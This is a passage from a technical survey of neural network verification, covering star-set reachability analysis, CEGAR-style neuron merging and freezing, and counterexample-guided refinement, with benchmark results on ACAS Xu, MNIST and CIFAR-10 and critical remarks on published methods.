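Tran and colleagues also changed the specification for the network with 421 leaves so that the network violated it, and found that 60 of the leaves reached the unsafe region. Computing the full set of counter inputs from these leaves took about one second, because the tree already existed.

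Image classifiers were much harder to verify. The test was to find, for a single picture of a handwritten digit, the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless on five networks. On the smallest network, with 140 neurons, the exact star method certified 0.0058 and the approximate star method 0.0048. Beyond 0.0058 the exact method ran out of memory, and on the other four networks it did not finish within an hour. The approximate star method handled all five. It gave the best results of the approximate methods on the three networks with several hidden layers and matched the others on the two with a single hidden layer.

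### Activations with other straight pieces

An exact step is possible for any activation whose graph consists of straight pieces, because each piece is an affine map on its own interval. NNV covered some of these functions, but without full formal definitions. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, at RWTH Aachen University, extended the method in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023), and the journal version is Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*. They treat four functions in detail:

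| Activation | Value at y | Children of an exact step | Enclosure for the approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | y if y ≥ 0, otherwise γ·y with 0 ≤ γ < 1 | up to 2 | triangle |
| Hard tanh | y, but no less than p and no more than q | up to 3 | triangle or quadrilateral |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 up to p, 1 from q, a straight ramp between | up to 3 | triangle or quadrilateral |
| Unit step | one constant below a threshold, a larger one from there on | up to 2 | quadrilateral |

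The steps for leaky ReLU and hard tanh resemble those for ReLU. For leaky ReLU, the negative child multiplies row j by γ instead of setting it to zero. For hard tanh, the outer children set row j to zero and the centre's corresponding entry to p or q. Because hard tanh has three pieces per neuron, the worst case rises from 2^N to 3^N leaves.

The journal version adds a general rule for any function with finitely many straight pieces, even one that jumps. An exact step creates one child for each piece that overlaps [l, u]. An approximate step collects the endpoints of those pieces and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Antal and colleagues prove that this hull is also the smallest convex set containing the function's graph on [l, u]. For ReLU, the endpoints are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the hull is the same triangle as before. For a function with n pieces,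 the approximate step adds one coefficient and at most 2n inequalities.

They also allow unbounded input sets. The exact step doesn't change, but the triangle loses a corner for each missing bound on y. As u grows without limit, the upper side a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l) becomes a ≤ y − l, and as l falls without limit, it becomes a ≤ u. If y has neither bound, only the two lower sides remain.

The published rules for the hard sigmoid need a correction when only one bound is finite. They limit the new coefficient by the bound, l or u, but the enclosure requires the function's value at that bound. These values agree only when the ramp is the identity. For p = −3, q = 3 and y ≥ 2, the rules require the coefficient to be at least 2 and at most 1. The star is therefore empty, so a verifier would accept it under any specification. Using the function's value at 2, which is 5/6, as the lower limit restores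 soundness.

Curved activations such as the ordinary sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces to split on. Antal and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable in most cases for networks with these functions, so a star tool can only approximate the reachable set.

### Star tools today

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and StarV, from the University of Florida and Toyota, both offer exact and approximate analysis. NNV has extended stars well beyond plain feedforward networks. Its latest version, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), applies the same triple of centre, generators and constraints to images, videos and graphs, and to networks whose weights are uncertain. It does not yet support the attention layers used in language models.

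NNV also has a mode for networks that are too large for any sound analysis. It samples inputs, fits a simpler model to the network and uses that model's errors on further samples to estimate an output set. In an object detector example, it guaranteed with 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution have outputs inside the set. The set may miss some reachable values, so it is not an over-approximation and the verdict is not a proof.

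StarV's main additions concern memory and probability. To save memory, it stores the generators of image sets in a sparse format that skips zeros. Using this format, Tran, Choi and colleagues verified the large image classifier VGG16 when up to 3,000 pixels in an image could each change by a very small amount. The hardest case took a little over two hours, while the other tools they tried ran out of memory or exceeded twelve hours. The result depends on few pixels changing, and each only slightly.

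To compute the probability of a violation, StarV puts a truncated normal distribution on the input set and adds up the probabilities of the unsafe leaves. The tree with 376,352 leaves comes from this experiment. It took StarV 1,287 seconds and NNV 13,740 seconds. The tree had 80,621 unsafe leaves, with a total probability of about 9 in a million. Ten million random samples gave an estimate of 0.4 in a million, or 4 violations, where the computed probability predicts about 90. Sampling error can't explain this gap, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

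The user can also set StarV to drop every star whose probability falls below a threshold. In the same case, this left 4,874 leaves and cut the time to 228 seconds, but the upper bound on the probability of a violation rose to 5 percent because the dropped stars might all have been unsafe. Most of the full tree was unnecessary for showing only that the network is unsafe, which nnenum did in 1.6 seconds because it stops at the first violation.

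The two basic analyses still have the weaknesses they had in 2019. Tumlin and colleagues ran both on 20 ACAS Xu networks with the property that accounts for most of the 2019 cases, with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Analysis in NNV3 | Proved safe | Found a violation | Unknown | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The approximate analysis, which took 0.7 seconds on average, settled more cases than the exact one. It can't establish a violation by itself, so the three violations it found presumably come from simulation. In the yearly competition, NNV runs a fixed number of simulations before computing any sets, according to Ladner and colleagues. In 2019 the approximate stars proved this property on all eleven networks tested, so the seven unknowns suggest that the earlier selection of networks favoured the approximate method.

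For such cases, a verifier needs to compute more than the single path but less than the full tree. Tran, Choi and colleagues plan CEGAR algorithms for StarV, in connection with proving that a network treats people fairly.

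## Refining a smaller stand-in for the network, 2020–2025

The first line of work to apply CEGAR to ReLU networks shrinks the network and leaves the search to an existing verifier. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons in a way that can raise the network's output but never lower it, until only a few neurons remain in each layer. If the small network's output stays within an upper limit, so does the original's. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, they undo some merges and run the verifier again.

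Pulina and Tacchella had already combined abstraction and refinement for networks in 2010. They enclosed sigmoid activations in rectangles, but they refined the abstraction arbitrarily after a false alarm and handled networks of only a few dozen neurons.

The merging method assumes a single output y and a specification of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons can convert many other specifications to this form. For example, to require that y2 exceed neither y1 nor y3, one adds the output ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) and requires it to be at most 0.

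### Sorting the neurons

Two neurons are safe to merge only if they affect the output in the same direction. Elboher and colleagues therefore label each hidden neuron "inc" if increasing its value increases the output, or "dec" if decreasing its value increases the output. They also label it "pos" if all its outgoing weights are positive, or "neg" if all of them are negative.

Most neurons in a trained network fit none of these classes because they have outgoing weights of both signs. The method therefore works backwards from the output and replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Every copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original neuron. Each outgoing connection is assigned to one copy, based on the sign of its weight and the class of the neuron it leads to. For example, a copy that feeds inc neurons is inc if its outgoing weights are positive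 and dec if they are negative.

The new network computes the same function as the old one, but an ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. Merging then has to offset this growth. Merging as far as possible leaves each hidden layer with at most four neurons, one for each combination of classes.

### A merge with numbers

To merge two inc neurons, the method gives the new neuron the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection and the sum of the two outgoing weights. For dec neurons, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead.

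*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect on a tiny network. The network has one input x in [20, 21], two hidden neurons a1 = ReLU(10x) and a2 = ReLU(x), and the output 3·a1 + 4·a2. Both neurons are pos and inc. The merged neuron has the incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and the outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7.

| | Formula for x > 0 | Output at x = 20 | Output at x = 21 |
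|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 34x | 680 | 714 |
| Merged network | 70x | 1,400 | 1,470 |

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 800. The original network satisfies it, but the verifier finds that the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20. This counterexample is spurious, and the only possible refinement is to undo the merge. The verifier then has to solve the original problem anyway, so the first call was wasted.

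The output rises so much because the weight of 4 now multiplies 10x instead of x. Merging works best for neurons with similar incoming weights.

Taking the larger weight is safe only if the incoming values are never negative. This holds after a ReLU layer but not necessarily at the input. In the two-input example from the earlier sections, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Merging the two neurons directly would give 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at (1, −1), where the true output is 2. Adding 1 to both inputs makes them non-negative, and the constants in the two neurons change to compensate. The merged network is then 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), with a maximum of 8. The true maximum is 2, so this bound is looser than the 3 from the triangles and even the 4 from interval arithmetic.

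The merge is so loose partly because it depends only on the weights. Using a smaller input set doesn't reduce the overestimate at a given input, whereas a triangle relaxation shrinks as the bounds on its neuron tighten.

### Choosing which merge to undo

After a spurious counterexample, Elboher and colleagues run both networks on it and compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that represents it. For each incoming connection, they multiply the difference in weight by the difference in the two neurons' values. They then split off the neuron with the largest product.

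In the paper's example, three inc neurons have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The merged neuron takes the largest weight in each position, which gives (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, while the merged one has the value 4. For each original neuron, the method multiplies the difference between each of its incoming weights and the merged neuron's by the difference between their values. The largest products are 3 · 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 · 2 = 4 for the third, so the method restores the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

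Removing the counterexample may take several splits. The loop always terminates because it merges only at the start, so repeated splitting eventually restores the original network.

### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier built around Reluplex. They tested it on 90 ACAS Xu queries, two properties for each of the 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou solved 35 on its own and 58 with merging. On the queries that both versions solved, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds.

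The networks that settled these queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues presume these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

Verification was almost always faster when merging went as far as possible than when it stopped as soon as one of a set of sampled inputs violated the specification. Stopping early leaves a more precise network, but also a larger one, so each call to the verifier takes longer.

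Merging did worse on 900 robustness queries, which check whether the preferred advisory keeps its lead over the runner-up when each input changes by at most 0.1. Marabou alone solved 893, but the version with merging solved only 805. On those 805, merging reduced the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds. In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later found that almost all of the 900 queries have a real violation. The short times therefore mostly show how quickly the tool finds a counterexample and give little evidence about proofs of safety.

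### The cost of starting again

This method follows the loop of Clarke and colleagues more closely than lazy abstraction does. Each refinement changes the network for the entire input set, and the verifier starts a new search from the root. A coarser network makes each search easier but produces more false alarms, which lead to more searches. Three papers from 2022 aim to reduce this repeated work.

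Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse results from one search in the next. Marabou branches on whether a neuron is active or inactive, so each search produces a tree. Suppose Marabou finds no violation in the branch where a merged inc neuron is active, but finds a spurious one in the branch where the neuron is inactive. The refinement then splits this neuron into v1 and v2.

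If v1 and v2 are both active on some input, the merged neuron was active on it too. The refined network's output is also never higher than the merged network's. A violation with both neurons active would therefore have appeared in the earlier search, so the verifier can skip this case. The same reasoning supports a stronger rule than the one in the paper. The merged neuron's value is never lower than v1's or v2's, so it is active whenever either one is, and the verifier could skip those cases too.

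The verifier can apply the rule only if both searches have made the same splits on the neurons concerned, the rest of their layer and the layers before it. The verifier must also have already fixed every inc neuron in all later layers as active and every dec neuron in those layers as inactive.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reusing results reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5 percent. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. The bookkeeping took nearly 10 percent of the running time. Reusing results also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any sound and complete verifier that returns counterexamples.

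### Attacks in place of verifier calls

Zhao and colleagues avoid many of the searches. A coarse network usually has many counterexamples, so finding one should not require a complete verifier. They first run an adversarial attack on the merged network. The attack starts from random inputs and repeatedly moves each one a small step that brings the output closer to a violation. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, the method refines the network and attacks again. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails.

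Attacks are also used to build the first small network. Neurons are merged one pair at a time until an attack succeeds.

On the same 90 queries, with a limit of three hours, the earlier tool solved 41 and the new one 62. On the queries both solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds. An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, while a search it could replace took 1,007 seconds. The new tool called the verifier once per query, which is the minimum because all 90 properties hold and only the verifier can prove them.

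The earlier tool had needed only 2.24 calls per query, partly because it often undid many merges at once. It therefore restarted few times, but each restart was slow because the search was long. Attacks can't shorten the final search, which has to prove the property.

### Raising the limit

Cohen and colleagues try to correct for the overestimate. They compute an upper bound u on the original network's output and a lower bound l on the merged network's output, both over the whole input set. If l is larger than u, the merged network overestimates by at least d = l − u on every input. Proving that the merged network's output stays at or below c + d then proves that the original's stays at or below c.

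In the tiny network, u = 714 and l = 1,400, so d = 686 and the limit rises from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, so the verifier proves the property without any refinement.

But the bound u = 714 already proves that the original network stays below 800, and this is no accident of the example:

- If u ≤ c, the bound proves the specification without any search.
- If u > c and d is positive, every output of the merged network is at least l = u + d, which is more than c + d. Every input then violates the query, even with the higher limit.

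When d is computed this way, raising the limit can turn a false alarm into a proof only where the bounds alone would have been enough.

The experiments nevertheless show a large improvement. Cohen and colleagues compared their tool with the 2020 version on ACAS Xu and on three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The time limit was two hours for the ACAS Xu queries and three days for the MNIST queries.

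| Benchmark | Finished, merging only | Finished, with the raised limit |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 |
| Digits, 144 hidden neurons | 396 | 576 |
| Digits, 320 hidden neurons | 230 | 718 |
| Digits, 224 hidden neurons in 15 layers | 595 | 529 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 |

They credit the raised limit for the difference, since both tools use the same verifier and the same merging steps. For properties that hold, simply comparing u with c at the start might have produced much of the same difference, but they did not test this. The higher limit may also lead the solver to different counterexamples. They note that small changes to a query can greatly change the running time, citing the 15-layer network.

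### Removing neurons

*Abstraction and Refinement*, by Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), changes the abstraction more fundamentally. It drops the distinction between pos and neg neurons, because inc and dec are enough to make merging safe. Preparing the network for merging then at most doubles its size instead of quadrupling it.

They also add a second way to shrink the network, which they call freezing. It replaces an inc neuron with an upper bound on its value, or a dec neuron with a lower bound. The neuron is now a constant, so the method can add its contribution to the next layer's constants and delete the neuron.

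In the tiny network, a1 lies between 200 and 210. Freezing it at 210 gives the output 630 + 4x, which is at most 714. The resulting network satisfies the specification y ≤ 800, which the merged one did not. Unlike merging, freezing uses the bounds on the input set, so it becomes more precise as the input set shrinks. It works best for neurons whose values vary little.

The method estimates how much precision each option would lose and chooses the one that loses less. Like the cautious strategy from 2020, it stops when a sampled input violates the specification. If a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the method undoes the steps that distort it most until the counterexample disappears.

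The order of these steps matters. Suppose v1 and v2 in one layer feed v3 and v4 in the next, all four neurons are inc, and the weights from v1 to v3 and from v2 to v4 are 1, while the other two are 0. Merging v3 with v4 first gives v1 and v2 each an outgoing weight of 1, and merging v1 with v2 then adds these weights to get 2. Merging v1 with v2 first gives the merged neuron a weight of 1 to each of v3 and v4, and merging v3 with v4 then takes the maximum of these weights, which is 1. Undoing steps in an arbitrary order could therefore produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. Liu and colleagues record the dependencies between steps in a graph and undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

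They tested their tool, NARv, on robustness queries for two image classifiers. One recognises MNIST digits and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The other sorts CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten classes and has six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The time limit was ten hours. δ is the largest change allowed per pixel.

| Network | δ | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with NARv | Average seconds, Marabou alone | Average seconds with NARv |
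|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 22 of 25 | 25 | 7,085 | 972 |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 15 of 25 | 25 | 17,063 | 2,458 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 7 of 25 | 20 | 28,465 | 8,057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 8,824 | 1,582 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 4 of 12 | 8 | 28,516 | 12,545 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0 of 12 | 7 | 36,000 | 15,242 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0 of 12 | 7 | 36,000 | 15,201 |

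NARv reduced the average time by 56 to 86.3 percent in seven of the eight settings. The averages apparently count each timeout as ten hours, so the real savings may differ. In the easiest setting, NARv was 65 percent slower, because Marabou alone took only a minute.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Planet, Ehlers's solver. NARv reduced Planet's average times by 41 to 78 percent. But Planet without abstraction solved all 100 MNIST queries, and at δ = 0.05 it averaged 1,276 seconds, compared with 8,057 for Marabou with NARv. On this network, the choice of verifier mattered more than the abstraction. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, and Planet alone solved only one of 48 queries.

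The comparison with the 2020 tool used ACAS Xu robustness queries, a one-hour limit, and Marabou as the verifier for both tools. For input changes of up to 0.04, NARv solved 886 of 900 queries. The earlier tool solved 233 when it merged as far as possible and 327 when it stopped early. NARv's final networks had 229 hidden neurons on average. The earlier tool's had 684 and 884, compared with 300 in the original network, because merging removed fewer neurons than the preparation had added by copying.

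### Similarity and proofs

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) keeps the merging approach but chooses the pairs differently, using a similarity measure that combines the neurons' output intervals, their values on particular inputs, their weights and the depth of their layer. It also uses adversarial attacks to generate the inputs that determine when merging stops.

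On ACAS Xu and MNIST, this reduced verification time modestly, by up to 11.61 percent for α,β-CROWN (a verifier that refines relaxations by branching), 18.70 percent for the verifier Verinet and 12.20 percent for Marabou. The paper also reports improvements of 26.64 and 46.87 percent over the two earlier merging tools. Its abstract gives the smaller figure for NARv and the larger one for the 2020 tool, but its introduction reverses them. The abstract's version is more plausible, since NARv was by far the faster of the two in tests by Liu and colleagues.

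Zhao and colleagues also found that in 28 of their 90 queries, the 2020 tool declared a merged network safe although it had a counterexample. The original networks were safe, so the final answers would have been correct, but only by luck. Some of the developers of Marabou and the merging tool confirmed the problem and traced it to networks that contain both very small and very large weights. Merging probably makes such networks more common, because it adds up outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues did not count these 28 queries as solved, which explains much of the 2020 tool's low score of 41. The 58 queries reported in 2020 may include similar errors.

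A proof that a separate program can check would expose mistakes of this kind. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, divide such a proof into two parts. The first shows that the small network satisfies the specification, which some verifiers can already certify. The second shows that the small network over-approximates the original. They describe this as preliminary work.

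### Abstracting the controlled system

CEGAR can also abstract the network's surroundings instead of the network itself. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) study networks that repeatedly choose the next action in a system, and ask whether any sequence of these choices can lead to an unsafe state. They group the system's states by predicates, as software model checkers do. To find the transitions between groups, a solver needs to consider only one decision of the network at a time. An abstract path to an unsafe state can be spurious because the system can't follow it, or because the network would choose a different action along the way. Refinement handles both cases by adding predicates that separate states. The merging methods, by contrast, verify properties of a single run of the network and refine by restoring neurons.

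## Mixing exact and approximate steps in star analysis, 2021–2022

After each refinement of a merged network, the verifier restarts its search. A star analysis allows a smaller repair, because it can make a single activation step exact in one branch of the tree and leave the same step approximate in another. A verifier that mixes exact and approximate steps has to decide which steps to make exact and how much of the tree to build before checking anything against the specification. Two early star methods each made progress on only one of these decisions.

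### Finishing one branch before the next

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes how nnenum, a tool written by Stanley Bak, drops the layer-by-layer order of the 2019 exact star analysis. The tool keeps a waiting list of stars, each stored with the layer and neuron it has reached. It removes one entry, applies the next neuron, and puts the result back, as two entries if the neuron is unstable. Once a star has passed the last layer, the tool checks it immediately and stops the whole search if the star contains an unsafe output.

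The tool searches depth first if it always picks the star that has advanced furthest, and breadth first, which is close to the 2019 method, if it always picks the one that has advanced least. The example network violates the specification o ≤ 1.99 near the edge x1 = 1. A depth-first search splits on y1, sets the negative half aside, does the same with y2, and finishes the leaf where both are at least 0. The output there reaches 2, so the search ends after one of the four leaves. A breadth-first search brings all four stars to the output before checking any of them.

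Bak and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first search on 180 ACAS Xu cases, four properties on each of the 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Depth-first search solved about 120 cases, including all of the about 90 that breadth-first search solved. The difference came mainly from networks that violate the property. On safe networks the two searches took similar time, since both have to visit every leaf. Depth-first search also needs less memory, because it stores at most one waiting star for each split on the current path.

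By 2020, then, a star tool was already growing its tree one leaf at a time, although every step in this mode was exact.

### Less work at each node

Most of the other improvements reduce the number of linear programs the tool solves to check whether a neuron is unstable. One is to carry a single concrete point with each star. If the point's value at a neuron is positive, the neuron can only be active or unstable, and the tool can determine which by computing only the lower bound. Without the point, it may need both bounds.

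Another uses the fact that a split only makes a set smaller, so a neuron that is stable over a star is also stable over both of its children. The tool computes bounds for a whole layer at once, and after a split it recomputes them only for later neurons that still looked unstable.

Bak and colleagues also tightened the zonotope pre-filter, which otherwise ignores the cuts. After a cut, they shrink the intervals of the zonotope's coefficients as far as the cut allows. A quick version uses only the newest cut, while a more precise one solves linear programs over all cuts together. In the first leaf of the example tree, the cuts are α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0, with both coefficients in [−1, 1]. Either cut alone still permits α1 = −1, so the quick version changes nothing. Only the precise version derives α1 ≥ 0, which follows from the two cuts together. On ACAS Xu, the quick version was still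 faster overall because the precise one solves two linear programs for every coefficient.

With all these changes and 12 parallel threads on a laptop, the tool solved all 180 cases within ten minutes each. On a separate property, number 9, which holds, it took 88 seconds, compared with 12,576 for the exact analysis in NNV, although both explored the same 338,600 paths. ERAN and Neurify, which combine over-approximation with refinement, took 318 and 393 seconds. If Bak and colleagues had compared these two only with NNV, exact analysis would have looked far slower than refinement on this property.

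A purely exact search does unnecessary work on property 1, which requires the "clear of conflict" output to stay at or below 1,500. On one of the networks, this output never reaches 1. A very rough enclosure is enough to prove the property, and Neurify did so quickly, while nnenum still had to follow every path. However, NNV's approximate star analysis proved only 68 of the 180 cases, and the exact search was also fast on all of those. The largest difference was 3.1 seconds for the exact search against 1.2 for the approximate analysis.

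### Splitting only after a failed proof

In his 2020 talk *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak presented the exact split and the triangle as alternatives at each unstable neuron. He said that "neither is always best" and that the challenge was choosing between them. *nnenum* (2021) first tries to prove the property with fast abstractions and splits on a ReLU when the proof fails. Bak's documentation lists three kinds of zonotope and the triangle star as the available abstractions. The tool remains complete because it can keep splitting until no unstable neuron is left.

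A failed proof triggers the split. Neither the paper's abstract nor the documentation mentions using the offending output to choose the neuron. If the search keeps the exact mode's fixed order, from the first layer to the last, it splits at the first unstable neuron that the star has not yet passed. Bak notes that the improvements to the exact mode also benefit the approximate analysis, so the depth-first schedule probably applies here too. If so, the tool takes one star, tries to finish analyzing it approximately, and discards it if the result is safe. Otherwise it splits the star and continues with one of the two halves.

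On the example network with o ≤ 2.5, this procedure gives the three-leaf tree described earlier:

| Star that the tool tries to finish | Largest output found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input square | 3 | split on y1 |
| y1 ≤ 0 | 2 | safe |
| y1 ≥ 0 | 3 | split on y2 |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0 | 2 | safe |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≤ 0 | 2 | safe |

The tree has one fewer leaf than the exact tree, but the tool has made five attempts instead of four. A search that ends with L leaves has failed L − 1 times, so it makes 2L − 1 attempts in total. If a failed attempt takes about as long as a successful one, mixing saves time only when it removes at least half of the exact tree's leaves.

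Over-approximation errors that accumulate from layer to layer make this harder. According to *nnenum*, they reduce performance when abstraction refinement is applied directly to networks. Suppose the example network had another neuron with the input y3 = a1 + a2 − 2.5. Its true range is [−2.5, −0.5], so it is always inactive. But the triangles for the first two neurons allow a1 + a2 = 3, which raises the upper limit of y3 to 0.5. The neuron is then treated as unstable and gets its own triangle, whose error carries into later layers.

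The mixed approach, with the optimisations evaluated in the paper, was very successful on ACAS Xu. At the first international verification competition, in 2020, six tools submitted results on 186 ACAS Xu cases. Bak reports that only nnenum verified all of them, each in under ten seconds. The 186 cases are presumably the earlier 180 plus one each for properties 5 to 10. If so, they included property 7, on which the exact mode had needed 99 minutes to find a violation. Mixing steps may not explain this speedup, because nnenum can also run attacks alongside its search, and an attack can find a violation.

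### Choosing neurons with a counterexample

In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) used a counterexample to choose which steps to make exact. Their tool, NeVer2, gives every neuron a refinement level. Level 0 means a triangle approximation, and any higher level means an exact split wherever the neuron is unstable. The tool already had a "mixed" mode, which goes layer by layer and selects neurons for exact treatment by comparing the areas of that layer's triangles.

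The new procedure works as follows:

1. Run the analysis with triangles everywhere. If no reachable output is unsafe, the network is safe.
2. Otherwise, pick a random point from the unsafe part of the computed output set.
3. Search for an input whose true output is close to this point. The search draws a cloud of random inputs around a starting point, moves to the best of them, and repeats until it comes close enough or runs out of steps.
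4. If the input found belongs to the input set and its output is unsafe, the network is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, use this input to rank the neurons, make six of them exact, and run the analysis once more.

The random search is necessary because an unsafe output's coefficients identify the input that causes it only if every step was exact. The search can miss a real violation, but this doesn't affect soundness, because the procedure never treats a failed search as proof of safety. Step 4 of the printed pseudocode tests only whether the input belongs to the input set and omits the condition on the output that the text requires, so a literal implementation would report violations that don't exist.

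Demarchi and Guidotti rank the neurons using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. It takes the network's output on one input and assigns each neuron a relevance, which is its share of the responsibility for that output. One version of the method multiplies each neuron's relevance by the area of its triangle and selects the six neurons with the highest products in the whole network. The other weights the mixed mode's ranking by relevance and selects one neuron in each of the six layers.

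Relevance measures how much a neuron contributes to the true output, which can differ greatly from how much its triangle contributes to the false alarm. In the example network, the false alarm is o = 3, and the inputs with the closest true output lie on the edge x1 = 1. Suppose the search in step 3 ends at the corner (1, 1). There a1 = 2 and a2 = 0, so the technique in its usual form assigns all relevance to the first neuron. But the first triangle is exact there, since it allows at most 2. The second allows a2 = 1 where the true value is 0, so it causes the whole error. Both triangles have the same area, so relevance decides the ranking and the first neuron is selected. Splitting on that neuron leaves the false alarm at (1, 1) in place, as the table above shows.

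The published procedure is also incomplete, because it refines only once and returns the result of the second run even if that run is again inconclusive. Repeating the last step with new neurons each time would make it complete, because eventually no triangles would remain, but Demarchi and Guidotti do not describe doing this.

They tested both versions on nine ACAS Xu cases where the property holds but the purely approximate analysis had failed to prove it. Because the search for an input is random, they ran each version ten times per case. They compared the two versions with only one other method, NeVer2's own mixed mode, which also analyzes six neurons exactly.

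| Method | Proved safe | Cases proved every time | Average seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed mode, areas only | all nine cases | 9 | 10.4 |
| Relevance times area, any six neurons | 58 of 90 runs | 4 | 12.3 |
| Relevance-weighted ranking, one neuron per layer | 55 of 90 runs | 4 | 10.3 |

Using the counterexample made the results worse. Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that their ranking doesn't account for how the triangles change during refinement. An exact step in an early layer tightens the bounds in later layers. The mixed mode measures each layer's triangles after the earlier refinements have taken effect, while the new versions take all areas from the first run. This explanation is plausible, but the mixed mode also doesn't use relevance. A version with the old areas and no relevance would have separated the two effects, but they did not test one. With only nine cases, the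 experiment is too small to judge counterexample guidance in general, but it does show that using a counterexample can give poor results when the method ignores where the approximation went wrong.

### Choosing steps and scheduling the tree

NeVer2 sets the refinement level for each neuron and applies it in every branch. Six exact neurons can therefore produce up to 64 stars, even if only a few branches need the extra precision. The tool builds this entire tree from the root before it checks the specification again, as in the original CEGAR loop. Only the choice of which steps to make exact is new. By contrast, the exact mode of nnenum checks each leaf as soon as possible but makes every step exact.

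Since depth-first search barely helped on safe networks, any large saving there has to come from leaving steps approximate. The schedule can still affect that saving when refinement depends on what the search has already found. If the first leaf reveals a fault in a step near the root, a verifier that repairs the step immediately avoids building the other leaves on top of it, whereas one that builds the full tree first has to discard all of those leaves.

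Later methods also tend to focus on one of the two decisions. Ladner and Althoff use sensitivity analysis to choose neurons, and reduce the approximation error neuron by neuron without splitting the set. Bandara, Chen and colleagues address the schedule, and criticise branch and bound for exploring its subproblems in a naive "first-come-first-served" order. Link addresses both decisions. He chooses the step by tracing a counterexample backwards through the tree, and combines this with two schedules, one that finishes every leaf before checking and one that finishes a single leaf at a time.

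## Tracing a counterexample back through a reachability tree, 2025

Link developed his refinement method in his bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, submitted in March 2025. Antal, who advised the thesis, later published a 15-page paper on the same subject with Link and Ábrahám, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Star-Based Neural Network Verification*. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *László Antal*, lists the paper under the 2025 conference on Reachability Problems, held in Madrid from 1 to 3 October according to its host, IMDEA Software (2025).

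Link's program extends HyPro, an open-source C++ library originally written for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It supports ReLU, leaky ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step. The analysis starts with every step approximate. If a final leaf contains an unsafe output, the verifier traces that output back towards the input set until it finds an actual input or reaches the approximate step that introduced the output. According to Link, nnenum does not do this search and always replaces the first approximate step. In the slides for his final presentation, Link claims only that his method is "potentially faster" than exact analysis.

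### One tree with exact and approximate steps

Each operation in the tree is either the affine map of a whole layer or the activation of a single neuron. The operations follow the same order on every path, with each layer's affine map first and then its neurons one at a time. The example network has two affine maps and two ReLUs, so every final leaf lies four operations below the root.

At two nodes of the same depth, the verifier handles the same neuron next, but it can apply an exact step at one and an approximate step at the other. Neurons 1 and 2 compute a1 and a2, respectively. In the three-leaf tree for o ≤ 2.5, the verifier approximates neuron 2 only in the branch with y1 ≤ 0, so the leaf there has three coefficients (α1, α2 and one for a2). The other two leaves have only α1 and α2.

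A violation in a final leaf is certain to be real only if every step on the path to that leaf is exact.

Link calls a node safe if all leaves below it are final and satisfy the specification. The network is safe if the root is safe, so proving safety requires a full tree, but a single final leaf may be enough to prove the network unsafe while the rest of the tree is unfinished.

The tree keeps the star at every node because tracing has to go back through these stars. An analysis without tracing can discard each star after processing it. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLU neurons, a single path from the root to a final leaf has more than 300 stars, so tracing requires considerably more memory.

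### Checking a final leaf

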